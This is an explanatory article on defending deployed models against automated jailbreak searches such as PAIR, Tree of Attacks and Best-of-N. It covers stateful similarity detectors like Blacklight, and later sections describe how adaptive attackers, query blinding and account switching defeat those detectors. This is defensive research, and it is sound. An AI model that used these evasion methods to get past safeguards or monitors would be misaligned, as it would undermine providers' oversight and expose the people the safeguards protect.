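# Detecting and limiting repeated queries as a defense against automated jailbreak search

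## How a jailbreak search works and what the provider sees

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers. A customer sends a request, or *query*, through a chat window or an API (an interface for other people's software) and gets a reply. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Many also run a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that checks queries or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

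People have found many jailbreaks by hand, by guessing and rewording prompts, and software can automate this work. In a *black-box search*, an attacker with no access to the model's internals sends it inputs and uses the replies to find an attack that works. Every attempt passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can record it. The defenses discussed here all rely on that record.

A serious attacker wants a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The first took so little time because the team already had a public attack that worked on it. The team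 has broken every model it has tried, but the effort varies widely, even within a single model. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Davies called time a rough metric, and it doesn't directly measure the number of queries. Still, a longer search usually means more attempts for the provider to notice.

### The two sides of the interface

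*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes the setting for attacks on image classifiers. The provider hosts the model, and users must open an account to query it. Each account requires some limited resource, such as a phone number or a valid credit card, so an attacker can open only as many accounts as their resources allow. The provider cancels an account once it detects an attack in progress. A company that sells access to a language model is in much the same position.

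*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, assumes an attacker who can send prompts, read the replies (including refusals) and adapt. The provider has the text of each query, the account that sent it, the time, and the verdict of any safeguard classifier. A *flag* is a record that a safeguard judged a query harmful or suspicious.

The provider's view has gaps, however. Many people use a model through another company's app, and their requests all arrive under that company's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled username or email address that lets OpenAI trace activity to one end user. Some business customers also have an arrangement called zero data retention, and OpenAI applies additional checks to each of their requests, presumably because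 it has less stored history to examine.

### The search loop

Automated searches repeat the same basic loop of proposing a prompt, observing the reply, and keeping what helped. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the common version in its guide to attacks on machine learning. An attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. The search needs only query access to each model, and no person has to step in between rounds.

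*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an early and much-copied search method. When an attempt fails, the attacker model gets back its own prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, and uses them to write a new prompt. A successor, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), tries several variants per round and uses a second model to discard unpromising ones before they reach the target. In both methods, the provider sees only the prompts sent to the target and the target's replies, because the drafting, scoring and discarding happen on the attacker's side.

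How quickly such a loop progresses depends on the feedback the attacker gets. Numerical scores are the most informative. Some interfaces return the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or a classifier's confidence, which let the attacker tell whether a small change brought the prompt closer to working even if it still fails. NIST calls attacks on classifiers that use such scores "score-based" and those that get only the final label "decision-based".

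A chatbot's ordinary reply lies between the two. It is informative, since a partial answer differs from a flat refusal, but somebody has to interpret it, and automated judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. The best judge agreed with the humans 88% of the time. They chose a different one for their experiments, with 76% agreement, because it seldom mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak.

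The least informative feedback an attacker can get is whether a query was blocked. A safeguard classifier that stops the exchange before any text appears gives only this single bit per query. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a search can succeed using that bit alone, though it triggers many flags. Providers still have some reason to return as little feedback as they can, because less feedback ordinarily makes a search longer, and a longer search is easier to detect.

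Many jailbreaks involve no loop. A table in the survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 attack methods, 28 of which work through query access to the target, some with the help of a model of the attacker's own. By a count of that table, 18 of the 28 need repeated feedback from the target. In the other 10, the attacker applies a fixed recipe and sends the result, so a defense that looks for searching has little to detect.

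### How many queries a search takes

Chao and colleagues capped PAIR at 90 queries for each harmful request, running 30 parallel attempts of at most three rounds each and stopping at the first success. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, they reported the average number of queries only for the requests where PAIR succeeded. The provider also sees the queries from failed requests, so the last column below includes them, counting 90 queries for each failure.

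| Target model | Requests jailbroken | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | about 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 9,000 queries, no success |

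The last column varies much more than the reported averages. Claude Instant's average of 13.7 queries is based on three successes, but an attacker working through the whole list would have sent the provider close to 3,000 queries for each success. When a model resists most attempts, its provider therefore has far more queries to examine.

Tree of Attacks got GPT-4 to comply with 90% of requests using an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries when Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 differs between the two papers because they used different benchmarks. Much of the saving in queries came from discarding weak candidates before sending them to the target. A variant that sent every candidate needed nearly twice as many queries for a success rate within 12% of the original. When Llama Guard, an open safeguard classifier, was placed around the target,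 the search still succeeded often, with fewer than 50 queries.

Best-of-N repeatedly sends variants of a prompt, and Xu and colleagues class it with the attacks that make small surface changes and leave the meaning intact. N is the number of variants the attacker is prepared to send, and only cost and the provider's limits keep it from running into the thousands. Chao and colleagues put GCG, an older method that optimizes a prompt word-fragment by word-fragment, at around 256,000 queries per request, but no provider receives those queries. GCG needs access to the model's internals, so the attacker runs the queries on a private copy.

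All of these budgets come from attacks on models of 2023 and 2024, which their makers have since replaced; a help page that OpenAI had online in June 2026 covers GPT-5.6. The figures give a sense of how many queries a search took against weakly defended models. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours in Davies's tests suggests that they are too low for a current model with a dedicated classifier around it.

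### What a search leaves behind

A search leaves three traces in the provider's records: volume, similarity between queries, and a high share of flags.

Query volume is the easiest signal to measure but the least informative. A student writing an essay can easily send thirty queries in an afternoon, and a busy app can send thousands in an hour, so someone running PAIR against a single request would hardly stand out by query count alone.

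Chen and colleagues give two reasons why successive queries in an attack on an image classifier lie close together. Each round takes only a small step away from the best candidate so far, and an attacker who receives only labels has to sample many points around that candidate to find which direction to take. This reasoning applies only partly to text. Best-of-N's variants are near-copies of one another, but PAIR and Tree of Attacks have a language model rewrite the whole prompt. Xu and colleagues rate the variety of the resulting prompts as high, meaning more than 100 variants with real differences in wording, syntax and line of argument. The attacker is still asking for the same thing each time, so a provider would have to compare meanings, which is harder than comparing strings of words.

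A jailbreak search produces a high share of flagged prompts because most attempts fail. PAIR's successful jailbreaks of GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, and nearly all the queries before the last one failed. Not every failure produces a flag, since the model can also refuse on its own or answer off topic. But where a sensitive safeguard classifier checks each prompt, an account that keeps probing it will collect flags at a rate few ordinary users approach.

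A *stateless defense* judges each query or conversation on its own, so it cannot detect any of this. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a recent example, analyzes a single prompt while the target model drafts an answer, and withholds the answer until it reaches a verdict of pass or block. Nothing carries over to the next prompt. *Stateful detection* judges a query using earlier queries that the provider has stored.

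An invented case shows the difference. A restaurant runs a chatbot that may talk about cooking but must not give away the recipe for the house onion soup. One account sends five prompts, each in a new conversation:

| Time | Prompt | Verdict on this prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | What is the recipe for the house onion soup? | Blocked |
| 10:00:21 | What are the ingredients of the house onion soup? | Blocked |
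| 10:00:38 | Which onions go into the house onion soup? | Passed |
| 10:00:52 | Which onions and herbs go into the house onion soup? | Blocked |
| 10:01:10 | Which onions and stock go into the house onion soup? | Passed |

Each of the five verdicts is defensible on its own. A stateless filter treats the last prompt as a first question and lets it through. If the provider has stored the earlier four, it can see five nearly identical queries in 65 seconds, three of them flagged, with each new one adjusted to the outcome of the one before. Sending each prompt in a separate conversation doesn't hurt the attacker's chances against a stateless filter, and real searches do this. In PAIR, the attacker model works from the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each candidate without any history.

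A curious cook could have typed the same five lines. Any detector that acts on such patterns has a *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate queries or users that it wrongly flags, and a provider with millions of customers must keep that rate low.

If the five prompts had come from five accounts, a per-account history would also have missed the pattern. Catching it would require *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions and possibly many accounts. At least one large provider, OpenAI, looks beyond the single query. It says that whether a user sees a safety message can depend on the request and on the account's recent activity, and that some versions of the message refer to "multiple flags". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message may seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations does not.

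### What the provider can do about it

A provider that suspects a search has several responses open to it:

- **Refuse.** The provider stops the query in hand; in the case of a failed check on a streamed reply, OpenAI's *Safety checks* specifies that no part of the reply goes out.
- **Delay.** The provider holds the reply back while it runs further checks, which OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* is careful to distinguish from a finding that the user broke the rules.
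- **Limit.** The provider sets a *rate limit*, a cap on how many queries an account may send in a given time, or, as NIST also suggests, restricts the total number.
- **Ban.** The provider shuts out the user for accumulated behavior, the severe end of *account-level enforcement*, which also includes warnings and temporary restrictions.
- **Patch.** The provider changes the model or its safeguards so that a jailbreak it has discovered stops working, for the person who found it and for everybody else.

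Refusals, bans and patches set the attacker back by very different amounts. A refusal uses up one query, but the attacker also learns something from it about what the model won't answer. A ban takes away an account. A patch can stop a jailbreak from working after the attacker has found it, which wastes the whole search.

An attacker may avoid most of this by searching on a *surrogate model*, one that they run privately and attack in place of the target. They then send the provider only the finished prompt, hoping for *transfer*, which is when an attack built on one model also works on another. Chen and colleagues conceded from the start that monitoring queries cannot, by definition, detect an attack prepared entirely offline.

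## Similarity detectors for attacks on image classifiers

Much of the early research on recognizing a search from its queries concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". The attacker wants to find an *adversarial example*, a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. This is the closest equivalent to a jailbreak for an image classifier. By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to recognize adversarial examples one picture at a time, but most had proved seriously flawed. Chen and colleagues instead tried to detect the search for an adversarial example from the attacker's queries.

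### Why an attacker's queries look alike

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to move the classifier fastest towards the wrong label. If the attacker gets back only labels, they have to find that direction by trial and error. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on two attacks that search for it in different ways.

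NES (natural evolution strategies) starts with a picture that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it step by step towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise. To estimate the gradient before each step, it uses 200 queries by default, requesting 50 labels around each of four points near the current picture. The share of labels around each point that match the one the attacker wants serves as a rough confidence score. Within each group of 50, no pixel differs from the central point by more than a thousandth of the brightness range. The samples have to stay close because those from further away would give a poorer estimate of the gradient.

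The Boundary attack follows the decision boundary, the border between images that get one label and images that get another, without estimating a gradient. It alternates a small step towards the original image with a random sideways step, and keeps a sideways step only if the label stays the same.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured this resemblance for eight attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Consecutive queries in an attack were on average 20 to 380 times closer together, pixel for pixel, than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

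The queries resemble each other because the attacker wants to disguise one particular picture. Chen and colleagues point out that someone content with any misclassified picture wouldn't need to search. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so about 13 ordinary photographs would be enough to find a mistake, and those photographs wouldn't resemble each other.

### The nearest-neighbor detector

Chen and colleagues' detector sits in front of the classifier and keeps a separate query history for each account. It stores every query for a limited time, or only a fixed number of the most recent ones. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the *k* stored queries closest to it (its nearest neighbors), averages their distances from it, and flags the new query if the average is below a threshold.

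Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 0.5. If a new query's three nearest neighbors lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags the query. If a customer accidentally uploads the same holiday photo twice among otherwise unrelated pictures, the three distances might be 0, 0.9 and 1.2. The mean is then 0.7, and the query passes because the detector needs several close matches to flag it.

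A detector's results depend on how it measures the distance between pictures. If it compared them pixel by pixel, an attacker could easily make similar queries look far apart, because a slight shift or rotation changes nearly every pixel without changing what the picture shows. The provider would also have to keep full copies of its customers' pictures, which takes up storage and puts the customers' privacy at risk.

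Chen and colleagues instead trained a *similarity encoder*, a small neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar lists. The detector stores only these lists and measures the straight-line distance between them.

The encoder learns from pairs of pictures. A positive pair consists of a training picture and a copy with a random change, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness. A negative pair consists of two different pictures. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the *contrastive loss*, as small as possible:

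L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encoder's outputs for a positive pair, and eⱼ and eₙ are its outputs for a negative pair. The first term is the squared distance between the positive pair's outputs, so training moves the two outputs closer together. The second term penalizes a negative pair only when its outputs are closer than a margin *m*. Chen and colleagues used a margin of √10, so m² is 10. A negative pair at a squared distance of 4 adds 6 to the loss, while one at a squared distance of 12 adds nothing.

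The provider keeps the encoder secret so that attackers can't calculate which changes would fool it. The encoder did no better than plain pixel distance against attacks that altered their queries only mildly, but it produced roughly four to eight times as many detections as pixel distance when attacks distorted their queries more heavily.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose the value at which the detector would flag 0.1% of the 50,000 training images, or 50 false alarms, if it received them all as queries in random order. That rate is lower than the false positive rate of about 5% accepted in some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples, but Chen and colleagues conceded that a real service might need an even lower one.

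With a larger *k*, the provider can raise the threshold without flagging more benign queries, and a higher threshold forces an attacker to space queries further apart. But a larger *k* also takes more computation, and the detector can't flag anything until it has stored *k* queries. In their tests, the usable threshold rose steeply until *k* reached about 50 and then leveled off, so they chose 50.

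After a detection, the provider bans the account and can clear its history. The ban may come immediately or after a random number of further queries. The provider may wait because an immediate ban reveals that the detector found the last query too similar to earlier ones. With enough accounts, an attacker could use this information to gradually work out how the encoder measures similarity.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the effect of delaying bans on a fixed schedule, assuming that no account sends more than about a million queries. If the provider bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits, but the attacker might need only half as many accounts. A finer schedule gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account and caps the information at 6.7 bits. They estimated that an efficient prober would get about 5.6 bits per account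 with no delay, so the finer schedule's cap doesn't guarantee better secrecy.

The query history is cheap to store. Each query takes 512 bytes, two for each of the 256 numbers. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time. A customer who kept that up for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at about 14 cents a month.

### Detections as a count of accounts

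Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of detections before an attack succeeds. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so this is also the number of accounts an attacker uses up to produce one adversarial example. The detector makes attackers need more accounts, but it doesn't make an attack impossible.

Both attacks eventually succeeded in every trial. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Versions that Chen and colleagues adapted to evade the detector still triggered at least 82 detections per success on average. These results hold only for a classifier that returns only a label. Chen and colleagues found an attack that succeeded despite the detector when the classifier also returned confidence scores, which gives providers another reason to limit feedback.

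It would be easy to conclude from these figures that the detector works 22 times better against NES than against the Boundary attack. In fact the difference comes almost entirely from the length of the attacks. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, applied the same detector to a different attack, one that hijacks a classifier to do another job, and spelled out the arithmetic. Because the detector clears the history after each detection, it has to collect *k* fresh queries before it can flag another. If an attack sends Q queries, the number of detections D therefore has a ceiling:

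D ≤ Q / (k + 1), rounded down

They illustrate this with *k* = 3 and ten queries. The detector stores the first three queries and can flag the fourth. It then clears its history, stores the next three, and can flag the eighth. The remaining two queries are too few for another detection, so the detector can make at most two, even if all ten queries are nearly identical.

With *k* = 50, the detector can flag an attack at most once every 51 queries. That limit gives 6,376 detections for 325,200 queries and 288 for 14,720, which match Chen and colleagues' counts to within rounding. The detector therefore flagged both attacks at nearly every opportunity. This is a good result for the similarity measure, but it also means that an attacker can use fewer accounts by choosing an attack that needs fewer queries.

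Researchers soon developed more efficient attacks. Four of the eight that Li and colleagues tested needed only about 1,000 to 1,400 queries on CIFAR-10, so they would require at most 19 to 27 accounts. These figures are only roughly comparable with 288, because the two groups of researchers measured the change to the picture differently. Jailbreak searches can be even shorter. Many of PAIR's successful searches against GPT-4 would finish before a detector with *k* = 50 had stored enough queries to make its first comparison.

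### The criticism of clearing the history

In the first version of their paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) objected that the earlier detector resets after each detection and so catches very few of an attack's queries. Attackers who lose an account keep what they have learned and can continue from another. Li and colleagues later gave an example of an attack that needed 328 queries. The detector caught six of them (1.8%), and the classifier answered the rest. An account that sends 50 queries or fewer can't trigger a detection.

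The 2020 version attributes the reset to the computation needed to compare each query with a long history. Chen and colleagues' design suggests a simpler explanation, that each account has its own history, so a new account starts with an empty one. Zheng and colleagues treat the reset as a stand-in for an attacker who switches accounts, a problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve.

### Blacklight

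Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, compares each query with every recent query from all customers, regardless of account, which makes it a form of batch-level monitoring. Comparing this many queries quickly is difficult. On their server, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes.

A common shortcut is a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same when somebody crops or recolors a picture. Li and colleagues found that such codes match pictures too loosely. One they tried, dhash, wrongly flagged over 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. They wanted a code that matches only when two pictures are almost identical, and Blacklight computes one in three steps.

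It begins by rounding the pixel values coarsely. The rounding formula is

Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋

where x is a pixel value between 0 and 255, *q* is the size of the rounding step, and the brackets mean rounding down. The *salt* is a secret random number, different for each pixel position, which hides from an attacker where one rounded value ends and the next begins. The rounding removes most of the tiny changes that an attack makes. Blacklight uses the rounded picture only for detection, and the classifier still gets the original.

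Next, Blacklight puts the rounded values in one row and slides a window along it, producing many overlapping segments. It runs each segment through a *one-way hash*, a function that always gives the same random-looking number for the same segment and is impractical to reverse. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. A 20-value window that moves one value at a time produces 3,053 hashes.

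In the last step, Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the picture's *fingerprint*. An attacker can't predict which parts of the picture will end up in it, because the selection is effectively random. The selection is also consistent, so two pictures that share most of their segments will share most of their fingerprint.

An invented example with six pixel values shows why small changes have so little effect. Suppose the values are 12, 61, 64, 130, 133 and 210, the rounding step is 50, and the salt is zero. The rounded row is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4. If an attacker changes the values to 14, 60, 66, 129, 135 and 208, the rounded row stays the same, and so does every hash. If only the last value changes, from 210 to 198, it rounds to 3. A window of three values gives four segments, and only the last segment contains the changed value, so three of the four hashes still match.

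To find matches, Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contain it. It looks up the new query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. If any earlier query appears more than 25 times, Blacklight flags the new one. This typically takes about the same time regardless of how many queries are in the index.

Li and colleagues also calculated how likely a flag is. Suppose two pictures have N hashes each and differ in D of them. If S is the size of the fingerprint and T the number of matches that a flag must exceed, the 2020 version proves that

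P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, j) × C(D, S − j) / C(N, S)

where the sum runs over *j* from T + 1 to S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the same calculation as for drawing S balls from an urn in which N − D are white, and asking for the chance that more than T of them are white. The expected number of matches is S × (N − D) / N. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that gives about 45 matches if 300 hashes differ and about 6 if 2,700 differ. With a threshold of 25, the tipping point is where about half the hashes differ, and the chance of a flag falls steeply around it.

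Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), with nearly the same settings for all four datasets.

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding step (q) | 50 | Detection improves quickly up to 50 and then levels off; false positives exceed 0.1% as q nears 100 |
| Window length (w) | 20 values; 50 for MNIST and ImageNet | Longer windows reduce both detections and false positives |
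| Window step (p) | 1 | Little effect on detection; larger steps save computation |
| Fingerprint size (S) | 50 hashes | Smaller fingerprints save computation; false positives become noticeable below about 20 |
| Match threshold (T) | 25 hashes | A lower threshold catches more attack queries and more innocent ones |

With these settings, the false positive rate on each test set was below 0.1%. The rate was higher on the Flickr photographs (0.37%) and video frames (1.74%), where legitimate queries resemble each other more.

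### How well Blacklight worked

When Blacklight detects an attack, it rejects the query but takes no action against the account. Li and colleagues considered banning accounts, but a false alarm would then harm an honest customer much more than one rejected query would, and attackers with spare accounts would continue. They also considered returning misleading answers, but this would take more computation and might accidentally give an attacker a correct one. Rejecting queries stops an attack only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries, so the share it catches, which they call *detection coverage*, matters more here than the number of detections.

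They ran each of the eight attacks 1,000 times on each of the three smaller datasets and 500 times on ImageNet, with a limit of 100,000 queries per run. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. For seven of the eight attacks, the first detection came after two to eight queries on average, and coverage was at least 96.8%. The Boundary attack took longer to detect, 18 to 42 queries, because it starts from a different picture and closes in slowly. Its coverage was about 64% on the smaller datasets and 95% on ImageNet.

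When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded. This result is most informative on CIFAR-10, where every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time without Blacklight. On the handwritten digits, one version of NES succeeded in only 1% of runs even without Blacklight. The Boundary attack's failure is perhaps the most surprising, since the classifier still answered about a third of its queries on the smaller datasets. Li and colleagues extended that attack to a million queries, and it still failed.

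In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, using five attacks. The results for Chen and colleagues' detector come first in each column.

| Attack | Share of attack queries detected | Average queries until first detection | Attacks that succeeded when the attacker persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with confidence scores | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
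| NES, labels only | 1.3% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% / 99.6% | 53 / 2 | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

The earlier detector's percentages are low because of its design. It can flag at most one query in every 51, or 1.96%, however good its encoder is. The last column assumes that the attacker always has another account ready. Chen and colleagues claimed only to make each attempt require more accounts, not to stop such an attacker. Their detector could still be a serious deterrent if accounts are expensive, but if they are nearly free, it only causes a series of short interruptions.

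Comparing queries across all accounts is practical only because Blacklight is fast. On CIFAR-10, with a million stored queries, Li and colleagues measured a delay of 4 to 8 milliseconds per query, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. The earlier detector took 12 seconds per query when they pooled a million queries into one history. Blacklight's fingerprints are 1.6 kilobytes each, about three times as large as the earlier detector's, but storage is not much of an obstacle. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million images a day, and fingerprints for all of them would take up about 480 gigabytes. They suggest clearing the database every day or two.

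Li and colleagues also tried a text version of Blacklight on a classifier for movie reviews. It replaces each word with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then rounds and hashes those numbers as it does pixel values. Against three attacks that needed between about 540 and 4,600 queries without a defense, it flagged the second query on average and caught at least 99.7% of all queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. None of the attacks succeeded. But those attacks made small changes to an existing review, so most of the hashed segments stayed the same between queries. A search like PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt each time, would leave far fewer segments for Blacklight to match.

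## False alarms, adapting attackers and later detectors

An attacker who suspects a similarity detector is in use can make their queries less alike, and the provider can respond by loosening the threshold for what counts as similar. But legitimate queries sometimes resemble each other too, and a looser threshold flags more of them.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, measured Blacklight's false positive rate on roughly a million small photographs. The rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% when they lowered the share of hashes that must match from about half to about 30%.

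### The trade-off in symbols

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. Their detector has a feature extractor H, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a threshold τ. It flags a query x if any stored query x′ satisfies

‖H(x) − H(x′)‖ ≤ τ

where the double bars stand for distance or length. The attacker takes a picture x and adds random noise δ, with standard deviation β for each pixel value. The false positive rate and the detection rate are then

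α_fp = P(‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ)

α_det = P(‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ)

where x₁ and x₂ are two unrelated natural pictures. Raising τ can only increase both probabilities, so the trade-off follows directly from the definitions. The theorems show what else affects it.

Hooda and colleagues start with a toy model in which H rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number, and the detector flags a query only if all its rounded values match an earlier one. For a picture with *d* pixel values, they show that

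α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − α_fp)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a single pixel and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of attack queries when β is 0.25, 68% when it is 0.5, and 38% when it is 1. Larger noise is more likely to push the pixel past a rounding boundary. With thousands of pixels, the formula gives a ceiling close to 100%, because it uses the chance that every pixel crosses a boundary. In this model one crossing is enough to escape, so the true ceiling is much lower.

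The main theorem replaces rounding with any extractor that roughly preserves distances, meaning that

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖

for two constants K_L and K_U. The proof has two steps. First, the detector can catch an attack query only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L. Second, a low false positive rate limits how large τ can be. If M is the average distance between two natural pictures, τ can't exceed K_U × M / (1 − α_fp). Together these give

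α_det ≤ γ(d/2, ½[(K_U/K_L) × (M/β) / (1 − α_fp)]²) / Γ(d/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Their ratio is the probability that random noise in *d* dimensions has at most a given length. The upper bound on detection falls when the attacker uses more noise or the provider allows fewer false positives, and it rises when natural images are further apart.

The theorem sets only a weak limit in practice. Noise of this kind is about β√d long, so the ceiling drops well below 100% only when the noise is at least about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. The false positive rate also has little effect on the ceiling, since cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the term in square brackets by less than 1%.

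Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that computes its fingerprint from the colors in small blocks of the picture. They estimated false positive rates using a million pictures from each of two collections, and detection rates by adding noise to 100 pictures. Changing the threshold to raise the detection rate also raised the false positive rate, and noisier queries made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise level β exceeded 0.01.

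Noise also hinders the attacker. Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated from noisier queries were less useful for fooling the classifier. This measurement is better evidence than their theorem on the same point, which can't be right as printed for very small β. A detector that forces attackers to spread their queries out can therefore slow them down even when it fails to detect them.

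α_fp is defined for a single pair of images, but Blacklight compares each query with everything in its store. If unrelated images match once in a billion comparisons, a query that Blacklight checks against a million others has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag. A busier service would therefore have a higher false positive rate per query at the same threshold.

### How many flags are correct

On a service with one million legitimate queries a day, Chen and colleagues' false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false flags a day. Whether this is tolerable depends partly on how many real attack queries the service receives. If there are A attack queries and N legitimate ones, and the detector flags a share *r* of the first and *f* of the second, then

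share of flags that are correct = rA / (rA + fN)

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of attack queries, with N at one million.

| Attack queries per day | Flags that are correct, at a 0.1% false positive rate | Flags that are correct, at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% |

When attacks are rare, most flags are wrong even though the detector rarely makes a mistake on any one query. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than catching more attacks. With 100 attack queries a day, catching all of them would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%.

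The consequences also depend on how the provider responds to a flag. If it only rejects the query, 1,000 honest requests a day go unanswered. If it bans accounts, a customer who sends 100 legitimate queries has about a 10% chance of being banned, assuming mistakes occur at random.

False alarms cluster on particular customers. Someone who uploads frames from a security camera, for example, sends many similar pictures, and the detector may flag one after another. A provider that waits for several flags before acting may therefore still act against honest customers, who would almost never reach that number if false alarms were random.

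### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Chen and colleagues expected attackers to learn about their detector, so they tried to defeat it themselves. Their main method, *query blinding*, disguises each query so that the detector won't connect it with earlier ones, but the returned label is still useful. NES succeeded in at most 55% of trials with simple changes to the picture, and triggered at least 119 detections per success. It did better with disguises from a neural network trained to produce them, succeeding in 76% of trials with 97 detections per success. The Boundary attack worked better without any disguise.

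From these results they concluded that "our defense remains secure against query blinding". They estimated that if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker trying not to lose any accounts would need more than a year to produce one adversarial example. They did not claim to have ruled out better attacks, which they left to future work.

Feng and colleagues developed a stronger method for adapting attacks and tested it on four detectors. Every rejection reveals something about which queries the detector treats as similar, and the attack uses this information to adjust as it runs. They applied the method to six existing attacks, using 100 samples for each combination of attack, detector and dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks.

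| Detector | Data | Original attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | Celebrity faces | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA | Celebrity faces | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and in every row at least one attack reached 99%. The detectors made attacks take more queries, but the increase mattered little. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,540 against Blacklight. At the prices of commercial image-recognition services, the extra queries cost less than a dollar for that attack and about $18 in the most expensive case.

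The fourth detector was Chen and colleagues' own. Feng and colleagues didn't need to adapt the attacks to its similarity measure, because each new account starts with an empty history. They ran the six original attacks across several accounts, with success rates of 98–100%, using between 2 and 21 accounts on average. The two shortest attacks needed only 67 and 146 queries.

The lowest counts overstate the change somewhat, because Chen and colleagues had mainly considered attackers who receive only labels and want one particular wrong label. The two of the six attacks that fit that description used 19 and 21 accounts, compared with 97 for the best disguised attack in the earlier tests.

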